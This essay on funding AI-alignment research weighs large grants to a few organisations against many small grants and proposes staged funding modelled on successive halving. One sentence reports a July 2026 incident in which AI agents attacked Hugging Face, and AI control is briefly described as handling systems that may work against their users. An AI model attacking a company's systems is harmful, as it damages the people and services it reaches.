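*Higher-order rich-club phenomenon in collaborative research grant networks* (Nakajima, Shudo and Masuda, 2022) found an advantage for a kind of concentration in grants that the US National Science Foundation gave to groups of universities between 2000 and 2020. The universities with the most such grants often worked with each other, and their joint projects received more citations per dollar than a comparison group. But Nakajima and colleagues dropped every grant with fewer than five papers, which removed half of the 14,081 grants. Some of those were too old or too recent to have complete records, but the cut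 probably also removed many of the failures. The study also measures how well connected the universities were rather than the size of their grants.

### What these studies leave out

About a fifth of the Québec researchers had no grants but still worked at a university. Mongeon and colleagues excluded infrastructure grants because a separate Canadian foundation pays for infrastructure. The data therefore omit the costs most likely to create a threshold, such as salaries, buildings and major equipment.

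The steepest gains came from roughly the first C$50,000 a year, which might pay for a student and some supplies in a professor's lab but wouldn't pay for one researcher at a new nonprofit.

The fitted curve couldn't have shown a threshold anyway, because β is the same at every level of funding. In an S-shaped response, β would start above 1 and later fall below it. The closest result to an S-shape comes from a 2009 study of German researchers by Schmoch and Schubert, which Mongeon and colleagues cite. It found that additional outside funding made research more efficient up to a certain amount and less efficient beyond it.

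Mongeon and colleagues also divided each grant equally among its applicants, so a C$10 million grant to forty people counts as C$250,000 for each of them. Their study compares well-funded people with poorly funded ones, and doesn't test whether forty people achieve more on one project or on ten. A funder can use it when deciding whether to give a professor a second grant, but it is a poor guide to whether five people with no employer should get $200,000 or $2 million.

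### The large grants of 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. At the illustrative $200,000 a year, the full grant would pay for 800 researcher-years, more than a year's work by all 620 people in the September 2025 technical headcount. The actual number of researcher-years will be much lower, because Resolution pays well above nonprofit salaries and expects to spend a lot on AI agents and GPUs, though not on large training runs.

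Irving's group wants "a critical mass of world-class researchers" working closely together on several related areas of theory and rigorous experiment. It will also pass a small part of the money to researchers elsewhere. A single large grant can therefore support several agendas, but Resolution's leaders, not Coefficient's staff, will choose among them.

Coefficient has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, which means safely using AI systems that might be working against their users. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an earlier grant of $36 million in November 2025. Redwood tried to grow quickly and then decided in 2023 to shrink, so these grants will test whether it can now manage rapid growth.

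The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received over $30 million in commitments during 2025. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The money also pays for a governance team, fellowships and workshops. FAR.AI names five principal supporters and says this variety will help it survive changes in the funding climate. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), an entry in a grants database, lists $28.7 million from Coefficient alone in September 2025. Unless the total was well above $30 million, nearly all of it came from Coefficient.

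LawZero's funding backs a single design, Scientist AI. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to develop it (LawZero, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. Some reports, including BetaKit's, omitted "up to" and described the full sum as secured.

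The grant will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and LawZero's own computing infrastructure in Canada. In February, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that LawZero hoped to grow to over 200 staff. A few months earlier, Arb Research had estimated that the whole Scientist AI agenda had one to ten FTEs.

Alignment philanthropists probably could not have turned this money into small grants. The Canadian and German ministers who announced it stressed safety, national control over AI technology and, in Canada's case, jobs. A government with those aims needs an institution and a computing centre on its own territory, which a hundred scattered researchers can't provide.

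### Coefficient Giving's reasons

In September 2026, Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, explained why it was making larger grants. She thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, though she is uncertain and believes most of Coefficient's work is worth doing even if such AI takes longer. She also expects many new donors to enter the field, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use their money well.

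When Coefficient believes in a team, it now encourages the team to ask for more money, including for bigger computing budgets and competitive salaries. Most of its grants over $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient took 12 days to make an initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, start an institute that draws mathematicians into AI safety.

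Most of these are reasons for spending quickly. They favour large grants because Coefficient is short of staff, and one person can investigate a single $20 million grant much faster than two hundred grants of $100,000. Oehlsen doesn't compare what Coefficient's large and small grants have achieved per dollar. She says Coefficient will keep rejecting some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

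### Programmes of smaller grants

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Manifund lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences among its backers, and OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organisation can ensure that very advanced AI is safe, and that some ideas are better suited to independent researchers. Canada joined Britain in funding alignment research in July 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025), over a year before its promise to LawZero, so it has backed both approaches.

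Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly funds academics, gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. Other programmes make far smaller grants. The website grantmaking.ai, part of Manifund, distributed $1 million from one donor among 33 of its 581 applicants. The average grant was about $30,300, enough for roughly eight weeks of a researcher's time at the illustrative price. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, many of which received nothing.

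BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made about 1,200 "rapid grants" averaging $3,000 and decides on them in five days on average. It has also given 95 people an average of $59,000 each to move into AI safety or biosecurity.

Small grants can also concentrate money on one agenda. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays only for work on making AI systems accept correction from people. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

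### What an average grant hides

The counts in Manifund's bulletin give a rough comparison of grant sizes. The 2026 figures run to the autumn, and those for the Survival and Flourishing Fund cover only its main round. The Long-Term Future Fund closed during the year.

| Funder | Mean in 2025 (number of grants) | Mean in 2026 so far (number of grants) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, main AI fund | $1.72 million (189) | $3.21 million (75) |
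| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $390,000 (88) | $549,000 (115) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $58,000 (20) | $53,000 (13) |
| Manifund | $41,000 (144) | $42,000 (167) |
| BlueDot Impact | $560 (17) | $7,300 (1,249) |

The funders with the most money have moved towards larger grants, while the mean grant at two of the small funders has hardly changed. BlueDot's mean grant rose mostly because of a new programme for career changers.

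Coefficient's mean is especially misleading because its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. The public list behind the table omits the Resolution grant. Adding it raises the 2026 mean from $3.2 million to $5.3 million, and the grant then makes up 40% of the total. Adding the grants to Redwood and Tsimerman's institute, which are also missing from the list, raises the mean to about $6.2 million. A median would better represent the typical grant, but totals and counts aren't enough to calculate one.

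The averages also combine grants of different lengths and purposes. Redwood's funding covers two years, while Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, covers three. Kairos received $50 million over two years to bring more people into AI safety. This may help alignment research later, but it isn't a research grant.

Even an accurate average wouldn't show how a funder divides its money among agendas. Resolution will use one grant to work on several research areas, while fifty small grants could all fund variants of the same method. To find out whether funding has become more concentrated, someone would have to sort the grants by agenda, as Arb Research sorts papers.

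### The case for a few large grants

Fixed costs are the clearest reason to avoid very small grants. A single pretraining run costs about $90,000 at current GPU prices, three times the average award from grantmaking.ai, so a recipient of an average award could not afford one. This evidence comes from invoices and price lists, which makes it stronger than most of the evidence funders have.

But fixed costs set a minimum budget, which is far below $160 million. The earlier budget for a four-person team that pretrains its own models was about $1.7 million a year, so Resolution's grant would fund about 90 such teams for a year. Resolution's theorists may not need a large group either, if Kenna and Berche's low estimates for mathematics apply to them.

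Resolution's better argument for its size depends on automation. It says AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that a theorist has more ways to check an answer than someone only trying to raise a benchmark score. If agents can test many ideas quickly, a well-funded group might do years of theoretical work in months. No published experiment has yet shown this for alignment theory as a whole, so the grant is partly a test of the claim.

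A shortage of capable leaders could also justify large grants. If only a few people can run an alignment organisation well, funding the fourth-best or tenth-best founder may achieve little. Coefficient is partly protected against a shortage of talent at Resolution, because it doesn't have to pay the conditional $52 million if Irving can't hire enough good people.

In the Québec study, Mongeon and colleagues think well-funded scientists may produce less per dollar because they spend more time coordinating projects, supervising newcomers and writing proposals. A large grant makes good use of scarce leaders if it brings several of them together with enough support staff, but it may reduce the research a good researcher does if it leaves that person managing forty people alone.

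Grantmakers are scarce too. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Directing $30 million would take about 17 grants of Coefficient's average size in 2025, but almost a thousand of grantmaking.ai's average size, which is more than one person could examine properly in a year.

Funders can reduce this problem by sharing the work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve grants between its main rounds. Funders can also scrutinize small grants less, since a bad $3,000 grant does little harm.

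The reason funders stress most for making large grants is the short time they expect before very powerful AI arrives. A small team may need years to win a second and third grant, hire people and move to larger experiments. Funders' experience also offers some support for large grants. Coefficient approved Resolution's grant in six weeks, while Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners by 1 November from two calls for proposals whose decisions were due in the summer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, with 115 grants, was also delayed. But small grants can be quick too, as BlueDot makes its decisions in five days.

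A short deadline also makes a wrong choice harder to correct. A funder with only three years can't try one framing and then another. It has to fund the alternatives at the same time, each with enough people to have a fair chance. Oehlsen's argument for speed therefore supports several moderate grants at least as well as one very large grant.

Large grants can also make a failure more informative, an advantage that funders rarely mention. If a funder gives a framing a 50% chance of being sound, and a large team would have an 80% chance of success with a sound framing, a single failure lowers the funder's confidence to 17%. Resolution has said it will look for evidence of why alignment is hard as well as for solutions, so even a disappointing result could be useful if its researchers publish it.

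### The case for many small grants

The best argument for spreading money is that nobody can reliably tell which framing of alignment is right. A funder that puts most of its budget into one design may learn in 2029 that the design could never have worked.

Funders could answer this argument by showing that they can choose grants that will succeed. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that its early bets on AI had "aged really well". Redwood is a good example, since OpenAI asked it to help investigate the July 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Berger was judging his own organisation's choices, and one success doesn't show how often those choices worked. A fair test would compare the results of all the early grants, including the forgotten ones, with what grantmakers predicted at the time. Success at investigating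 incidents also isn't evidence that Redwood's approach will solve alignment.

Uncertainty about framings is a reason to fund several of them, but not to make every grant tiny. A funder with $160 million could give ten teams $16 million each, far more than a small experimental group costs. For this argument, the choice between one team and ten matters more than the choice between a $30,000 grant and a $300,000 one.

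Open calls can also turn up projects that a funder relying on its own contacts wouldn't learn about. Coefficient Giving planned a modest call for organisations that help people change careers, but received so many good applications that it funded far more than it had intended. It gave about $13 million to 28 organisations, an average of about $464,000 each. These weren't research projects, but an open call for research could have a similar result.

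A more direct reason to make small grants is that some agendas are cheap. Timaeus started on $143,000, and two or three mathematicians can develop a theory for years. A fine-tuning project may need very little money if its researchers already have salaries. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, a $3,000 rapid grant from BlueDot buys more than 650 GPU-hours, far more than some published studies have used.

A postdoctoral researcher who receives a few thousand dollars for computing is in much the same position as the Québec professors. The finding that returns fall as grants grow is therefore most relevant to researchers like this, and many small grants make sense for them. Someone who has left a job to do research full time may run out of money before the first useful experiment if a grant covers only eight weeks' pay. A funder should be ready to support such a person for at least a year or leave the project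 to someone else.

Some people also worry that one dominant agenda will draw newcomers away from everything else. If LawZero reaches 200 staff, it will be about a third as large as the whole technical field was in September 2025, although not all of its staff will be researchers. Resolution's high salaries could also attract researchers from five-person groups, and losing two might push such a group below its minimum scale. Early advantages can also last. Parhizkari and Ghiasi cite studies in which people and institutions that had already won funding were more likely to win it again.

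Nobody has measured how much this happens in alignment. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known crowded method, but they are poor evidence against large grants because newcomers took them up for the quick publications. Small, short grants could encourage the same behaviour, since someone with three months of funding has good reason to pick a project that will produce a paper in two months. A funder that wants to prevent crowding has to look at which agendas its applicants choose, and may need to offer longer grants to people who choose less popular ones.

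## Starting agendas small and scaling the survivors

With staged funding, a funder makes small first grants to many agendas, then larger ones to those whose first results look best. It can try more framings than it could afford to fund in full and still finish with a few teams above their minimum viable scale. This works only if early results predict later ones reasonably well.

### Successive halving

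Machine-learning engineers face a similar problem when they choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training a model. They may have hundreds of combinations to try but only enough computing time to train a few models fully. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied an existing algorithm, successive halving, to this problem. It divides the budget equally among several rounds. Each round splits its share equally among the remaining options, then drops the worse half.

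With a budget B and n options at the start, there are log₂n rounds (rounded up). In a round with S options left, each one gets

B/(S·log₂n).

Suppose a funder has 48 researcher-years and eight agendas. There are then three rounds of 16 researcher-years each.

| Round | Agendas | Researcher-years for each | Total so far for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 14 |

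Each finalist receives 14 researcher-years, whereas an equal split would give every agenda 6. The algorithm would then select the better finalist, but a funder can keep both. If the teams have two people in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third, the plan takes three years and employs sixteen people throughout, at an illustrative cost of $3.2 million a year.

By dropping bad settings early, Jamieson and Talwalkar typically reached about the same accuracy as the standard methods ten times faster in their experiments. But they point out that an option's early results might approach their final level "arbitrarily slowly and we would never know it", so early tests can never completely rule an option out. Engineers can use thousands of past training runs to judge how soon a bad setting can usually be identified, but funders have no such record for alignment agendas.

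### When the first cut is noise

If agendas show nothing before 4 researcher-years, a funder who cuts eight agendas to four after 2 researcher-years each is choosing more or less at random. Suppose a sound agenda has only a 5% chance of producing a visible result in the first round. By the earlier formula for failed attempts, a first round with no visible result lowers the funder's confidence that the agenda is sound only from 50% to 49%.

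In practice the cut would be worse than random, because the funder would keep whichever agendas had results to show. If four experimental agendas can each produce a paper within 2 researcher-years, whether or not their framing is sound, and four theory agendas can't, all the experimental agendas survive and all the theory agendas close. A random cut would have kept two theory agendas on average. The funder also loses variety, since the survivors are more likely to share assumptions and fail together. By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center had used about sixteen researcher-years, more than a finalist gets in all three rounds, without reaching its target.

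The next table compares ways to spend the 48 researcher-years. It assumes that each agenda independently has a 20% chance of being sound, and that a sound agenda succeeds once it has had 14 researcher-years. It also assumes that the funder can't tell whether an agenda is sound until the agenda has had a certain amount of work, and then can tell perfectly. The last three columns give the chance of at least one success if that amount is 2, 4 or 8 researcher-years.

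| Plan | At 2 | At 4 | At 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agendas with 16 each and no cuts | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Successive halving from eight agendas | 83% | 59% | 36% |
| Seven agendas with 4 each, then 10 more for the best two | 79% | 79% | 36% |
| Four agendas with 8 each, then 8 more for the best two | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Three separate contests with different starting sizes | 67% | 59% | 49% |

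Successive halving is the best plan if the funder can tell early which agendas are sound. If that takes 8 researcher-years per agenda, both cuts are random, and the funder would do better to pick three agendas and fund them without cuts. A longer first stage does little harm when the signal comes early and helps a lot when it comes at 4 researcher-years. If the three columns are equally likely, starting seven agendas with 4 researcher-years each gives the best average, 65%, compared with 59% for successive halving. Starting four agendas with 8 researcher-years each beats the plan without cuts in every column. These figures overstate the results of all the staged plans, because no real funder can tell perfectly which agendas are sound.

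### Protecting slow agendas

In the plan with seven agendas, a funder could also promise one slow theory agenda the full 14 researcher-years, enough for two people for seven years, and let the other six compete for the remaining place. This changes neither the total cost nor, in any column, the chance of at least one success. The funder gives up some chance of a second success, because it has to keep the protected agenda even if two of the others turn out to be better. It also has to choose the protected agenda at the start, when it knows least about all seven.

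A different remedy is to judge slow agendas by intermediate products. For a theory agenda, these might be a precise conjecture that outside mathematicians choose to work on, or a definition that handles a case where earlier ones failed. For experimental work, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recommends choosing a distant goal, such as making models believe that nobody is testing them, then finding a "proxy task" that researchers can measure today. The proxy should show whether a finding is useful as well as whether it is true.

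Sparse autoencoders show how an intermediate product can mislead. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs a model's internal activity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data with known features. A funder who judged by reconstruction would have passed three of the four leading designs, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

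### Several starting sizes at once

Successive halving requires the user to choose how many options to start with, and the right number depends on how soon the good ones stand out. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids this choice by running successive halving several times, in "brackets" with different starting sizes. In its main example, which keeps a third of the options after each round, the five brackets start with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 options and initially give each option 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units of training respectively, with no cuts in the last bracket.

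They tested this example on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The bracket that started 27 options did best, and the full Hyperband method, which doesn't require knowing the best bracket in advance, did nearly as well. But on two of three harder image datasets, the bracket with the most options and the earliest cuts did much better than everything else, including Hyperband. Early results in machine learning are often informative, so cutting quickly can work well.

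This insurance is expensive, since five brackets cost about five times as much as one. The last row of the table of plans shows what happens when a funder squeezes the idea into 48 researcher-years:

- Two agendas start with 2 researcher-years each, and the better one gets 12 more.
- Two start with 4 each, and the better one gets 10 more.
- One gets 14 with no cut.

This plan never does worse than funding three agendas outright, but its average is only 58%, because the budget is too small to divide three ways. Several funders could do better together if one made small grants with early cuts while another made long grants to a few teams. The field would then have different brackets without one funder paying for them all. The funders would have to tell each other which agendas they had dropped and why.

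### Two experiments with AI agents

Experiments on people's research careers would take decades, but AI agents can repeat a research project many times in a few days. Two studies from 2026 compared ways for agents to spend a fixed budget.

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, built a system that keeps a branching set of research plans and decides which branch to work on next. The probability of choosing a branch is proportional to Q^α, where Q is the average score of the branch so far. The exponent is

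α = min(1/r, 10),

where r is the share of the budget left. Take two branches with scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The system picks the better one 67% of the time at the start, 80% of the time when half the budget is left, and almost always when only a tenth is left. It therefore explores early and concentrates late, without a fixed date for any cut.

On twelve tasks in which agents tried to rediscover published AI findings, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774, compared with 0.702 for a system that kept refining a single line of work. PrimeScientist made about half as many attempts (13.3 against 27) under the same limit on text. One task accounts for much of the difference in scores, and without it the averages are 0.753 and 0.727.

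That comparison changed the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the spending rule. In a more controlled test on six tasks, Yu and colleagues changed only the exponent. The adaptive rule averaged 0.537, and three fixed rules averaged between 0.452 and 0.507. But the adaptive rule was best on only three of the six tasks, and each average is based on two or three runs per task, with no test of statistical significance.

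The other study is more relevant to fragmentation. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) let a small language model improve the written instructions that guide it through simulated household tasks. The instructions had four parts: the agent's role, strategy, output format and rules for checking its own work. The budget was 64 practice runs.

| How the agent spent its practice runs | Success on 134 new tasks | p-value against no changes |
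|---|---|---|
| No changes to the instructions | 64.2% | – |
| 16 on each of the four parts | 65.7% | 0.62 |
| 32 on self-checking alone | 76.1% | 0.0046 |
| 64 on self-checking alone | 72.4% | 0.07 |

Splitting the budget failed because the software took about 16 runs to test and accept one change. Each part had barely enough runs for a single attempt, and none of the attempts led to an accepted change. The instructions stayed the same, so the gain from 64.2% to 65.7% was noise.

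Concentrating the budget gave a significant gain with 32 runs but not with 64, and more practice shouldn't have made the agent worse, so the true size of the gain is uncertain. On a second benchmark, about online shopping, concentrating gave no significant gain. Nguyen and colleagues also had to spend 32 runs on each of the four parts separately to find out that self-checking was the one that mattered. That came to 128 runs, twice the budget they were trying to allocate. A funder who concentrates on one agenda without such a search may choose the equivalent of one of the three parts that didn't matter.

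Both results fit the general argument about thresholds, but they are weak evidence about human research. Agents get a numerical score soon after each attempt that measures exactly what the experimenters want. They can also be stopped and restarted without loss, whereas human researchers may resign when their agenda loses its budget. Nguyen and colleagues could calculate their threshold from the software's settings, while the minimum for an alignment agenda is mostly guesswork.

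### What a stage gate needs

A stage gate is a point at which a funder decides whether to keep funding a project. For an alignment agenda, the gate needs a stated question, a date, a result that would end the agenda, and a judge from outside the agenda.

In a hypothetical gate, an interpretability team might agree to show within eighteen months that its method detects harmful requests more accurately than a simple classifier in kinds of text the method wasn't trained on. Someone who works on rival detection methods would choose three datasets the team hasn't seen and run the test. If the method didn't beat the classifier on at least two of them, the funder would stop paying for it.

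The comparison with a simple method is essential. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how researchers who wanted sparse autoencoders to succeed kept finding promising results, then saw the advantage disappear each time they looked hard for a strong alternative. A small first grant covers the work that produces the promising result, but often not the search for a strong alternative. An early funding review without that comparison would therefore have encouraged more spending on sparse autoencoders.

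The deadline and the result that would end the agenda have to fit the size of the grant. If a sound agenda has only a 30% chance of passing this test, a failure lowers the funder's confidence that the agenda is sound from 50% to 41%, which hardly justifies closing it. A funder can ask the team to estimate this chance before it starts, and should lengthen the first stage if the estimate is low.

An outside judge reduces the temptation to explain a failure away. But few outsiders understand a new theory well enough to judge it, and those who do may be collaborators or committed critics. Successive halving with eight agendas also needs fourteen assessments over three rounds, and grantmakers are scarce. Jamieson and Talwalkar note that in some problems, evaluating an option takes far more resources than running it for another round. This is probably true of a small theory group, for which a careful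 outside review could cost as much as several months of research. That is another reason to have fewer gates.

### Agendas that set tests or stopped

No alignment agenda seems to have published all four parts of such a gate before starting, but several have done some of it.

Google DeepMind's decision to cut back its research on sparse autoencoders is the clearest case of researchers reducing their effort because of their own evidence. In one of the tests behind the decision, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues checked whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity. The question was clear and the comparison was fair, but the researchers were judging their own method. They deserve credit for publishing the negative result,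 and a funder can't count on every team to do the same.

When Timaeus announced itself in 2023, it said it was already running a research sprint to test the assumptions of developmental interpretability. One was that structure in a network forms through phase transitions, which are sudden changes during training that researchers can detect. After four months, Timaeus reported that the work had greatly reduced its uncertainty and made it "substantially more confident in the research agenda", though this group too was judging its own results. Four months was enough because small networks could provide the evidence.

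The largest staged programme ended before awarding its main grant. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, wanted to develop AI systems whose safety people could verify mathematically. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first phase paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. One non-profit would then have received £18 million. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for applications for the large grant and scheduled the work from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

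ARIA cancelled the second phase instead. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the capabilities the £18 million was meant to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

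By funding the agenda in stages, ARIA avoided committing £18 million to work it no longer thought useful. But the first phase had paid for proposals, not experiments, so the decision provides little evidence about whether the agenda could have succeeded. Everyone Dalrymple mentions as taking part in the decision worked at ARIA. The episode also suggests that funders could decide in advance to end an agenda if AI developers seem likely to do the same work without a grant.

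ARIA's 2026 call for secure software uses much shorter stages. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks each system they build. Eight weeks can be long enough because a computer can check the proofs and an attacker can look for flaws right away, but the same schedule would not work for agent foundations.

Some conditions for further funding depend on a team's growth rather than its findings. Resolution, for example, could meet the hiring and computing conditions on the last $52 million of its grant even if the framing behind its research can't work.

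### What the cuts cost people

In the successive-halving plan, a researcher who joins an agenda in the first year has a 75% chance of seeing it close within two years, because only one agenda in four survives both cuts. Someone straight out of university may accept those odds, but few people with a family or a permanent job will, as Hobbhahn observed of independent research in general. If the first stage attracts only beginners, some agendas will fail because their staff are inexperienced, and the funder may wrongly blame the idea.

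The plan also assumes that people can change agendas without losing time. After the first year, four two-person teams close, and each of the four survivors needs two more people. After the second, two four-person teams close, and each of the two finalists needs four more, for a total of sixteen moves. If each person takes six months to become useful in a new agenda, the moves use up 8 researcher-years, or a sixth of the budget. Hiring newcomers instead would probably take at least as long and would leave the original researchers without jobs.

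Restarting an agenda that was cut by mistake also takes a lot of researcher time. After the team dissolves, its leader may take another job, and people may forget why the code works as it does. A new team of four that needs six months to catch up would use 2 researcher-years, a whole first-round grant, before it learned anything new. If a gate's result is unclear, keeping one person on the agenda for another year may use less of the budget than cutting the agenda and restarting it later.

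A funder can avoid much of this problem by guaranteeing researchers' jobs while the agendas compete. The plan employs sixteen people each year, so 48 researcher-years is exactly enough to promise all of them three years' pay. A shared employer could sign the contracts and move people to other agendas when theirs closes. Some would refuse to work on a framing they didn't believe in, so the employer would need to ask candidates which other agendas they would join.
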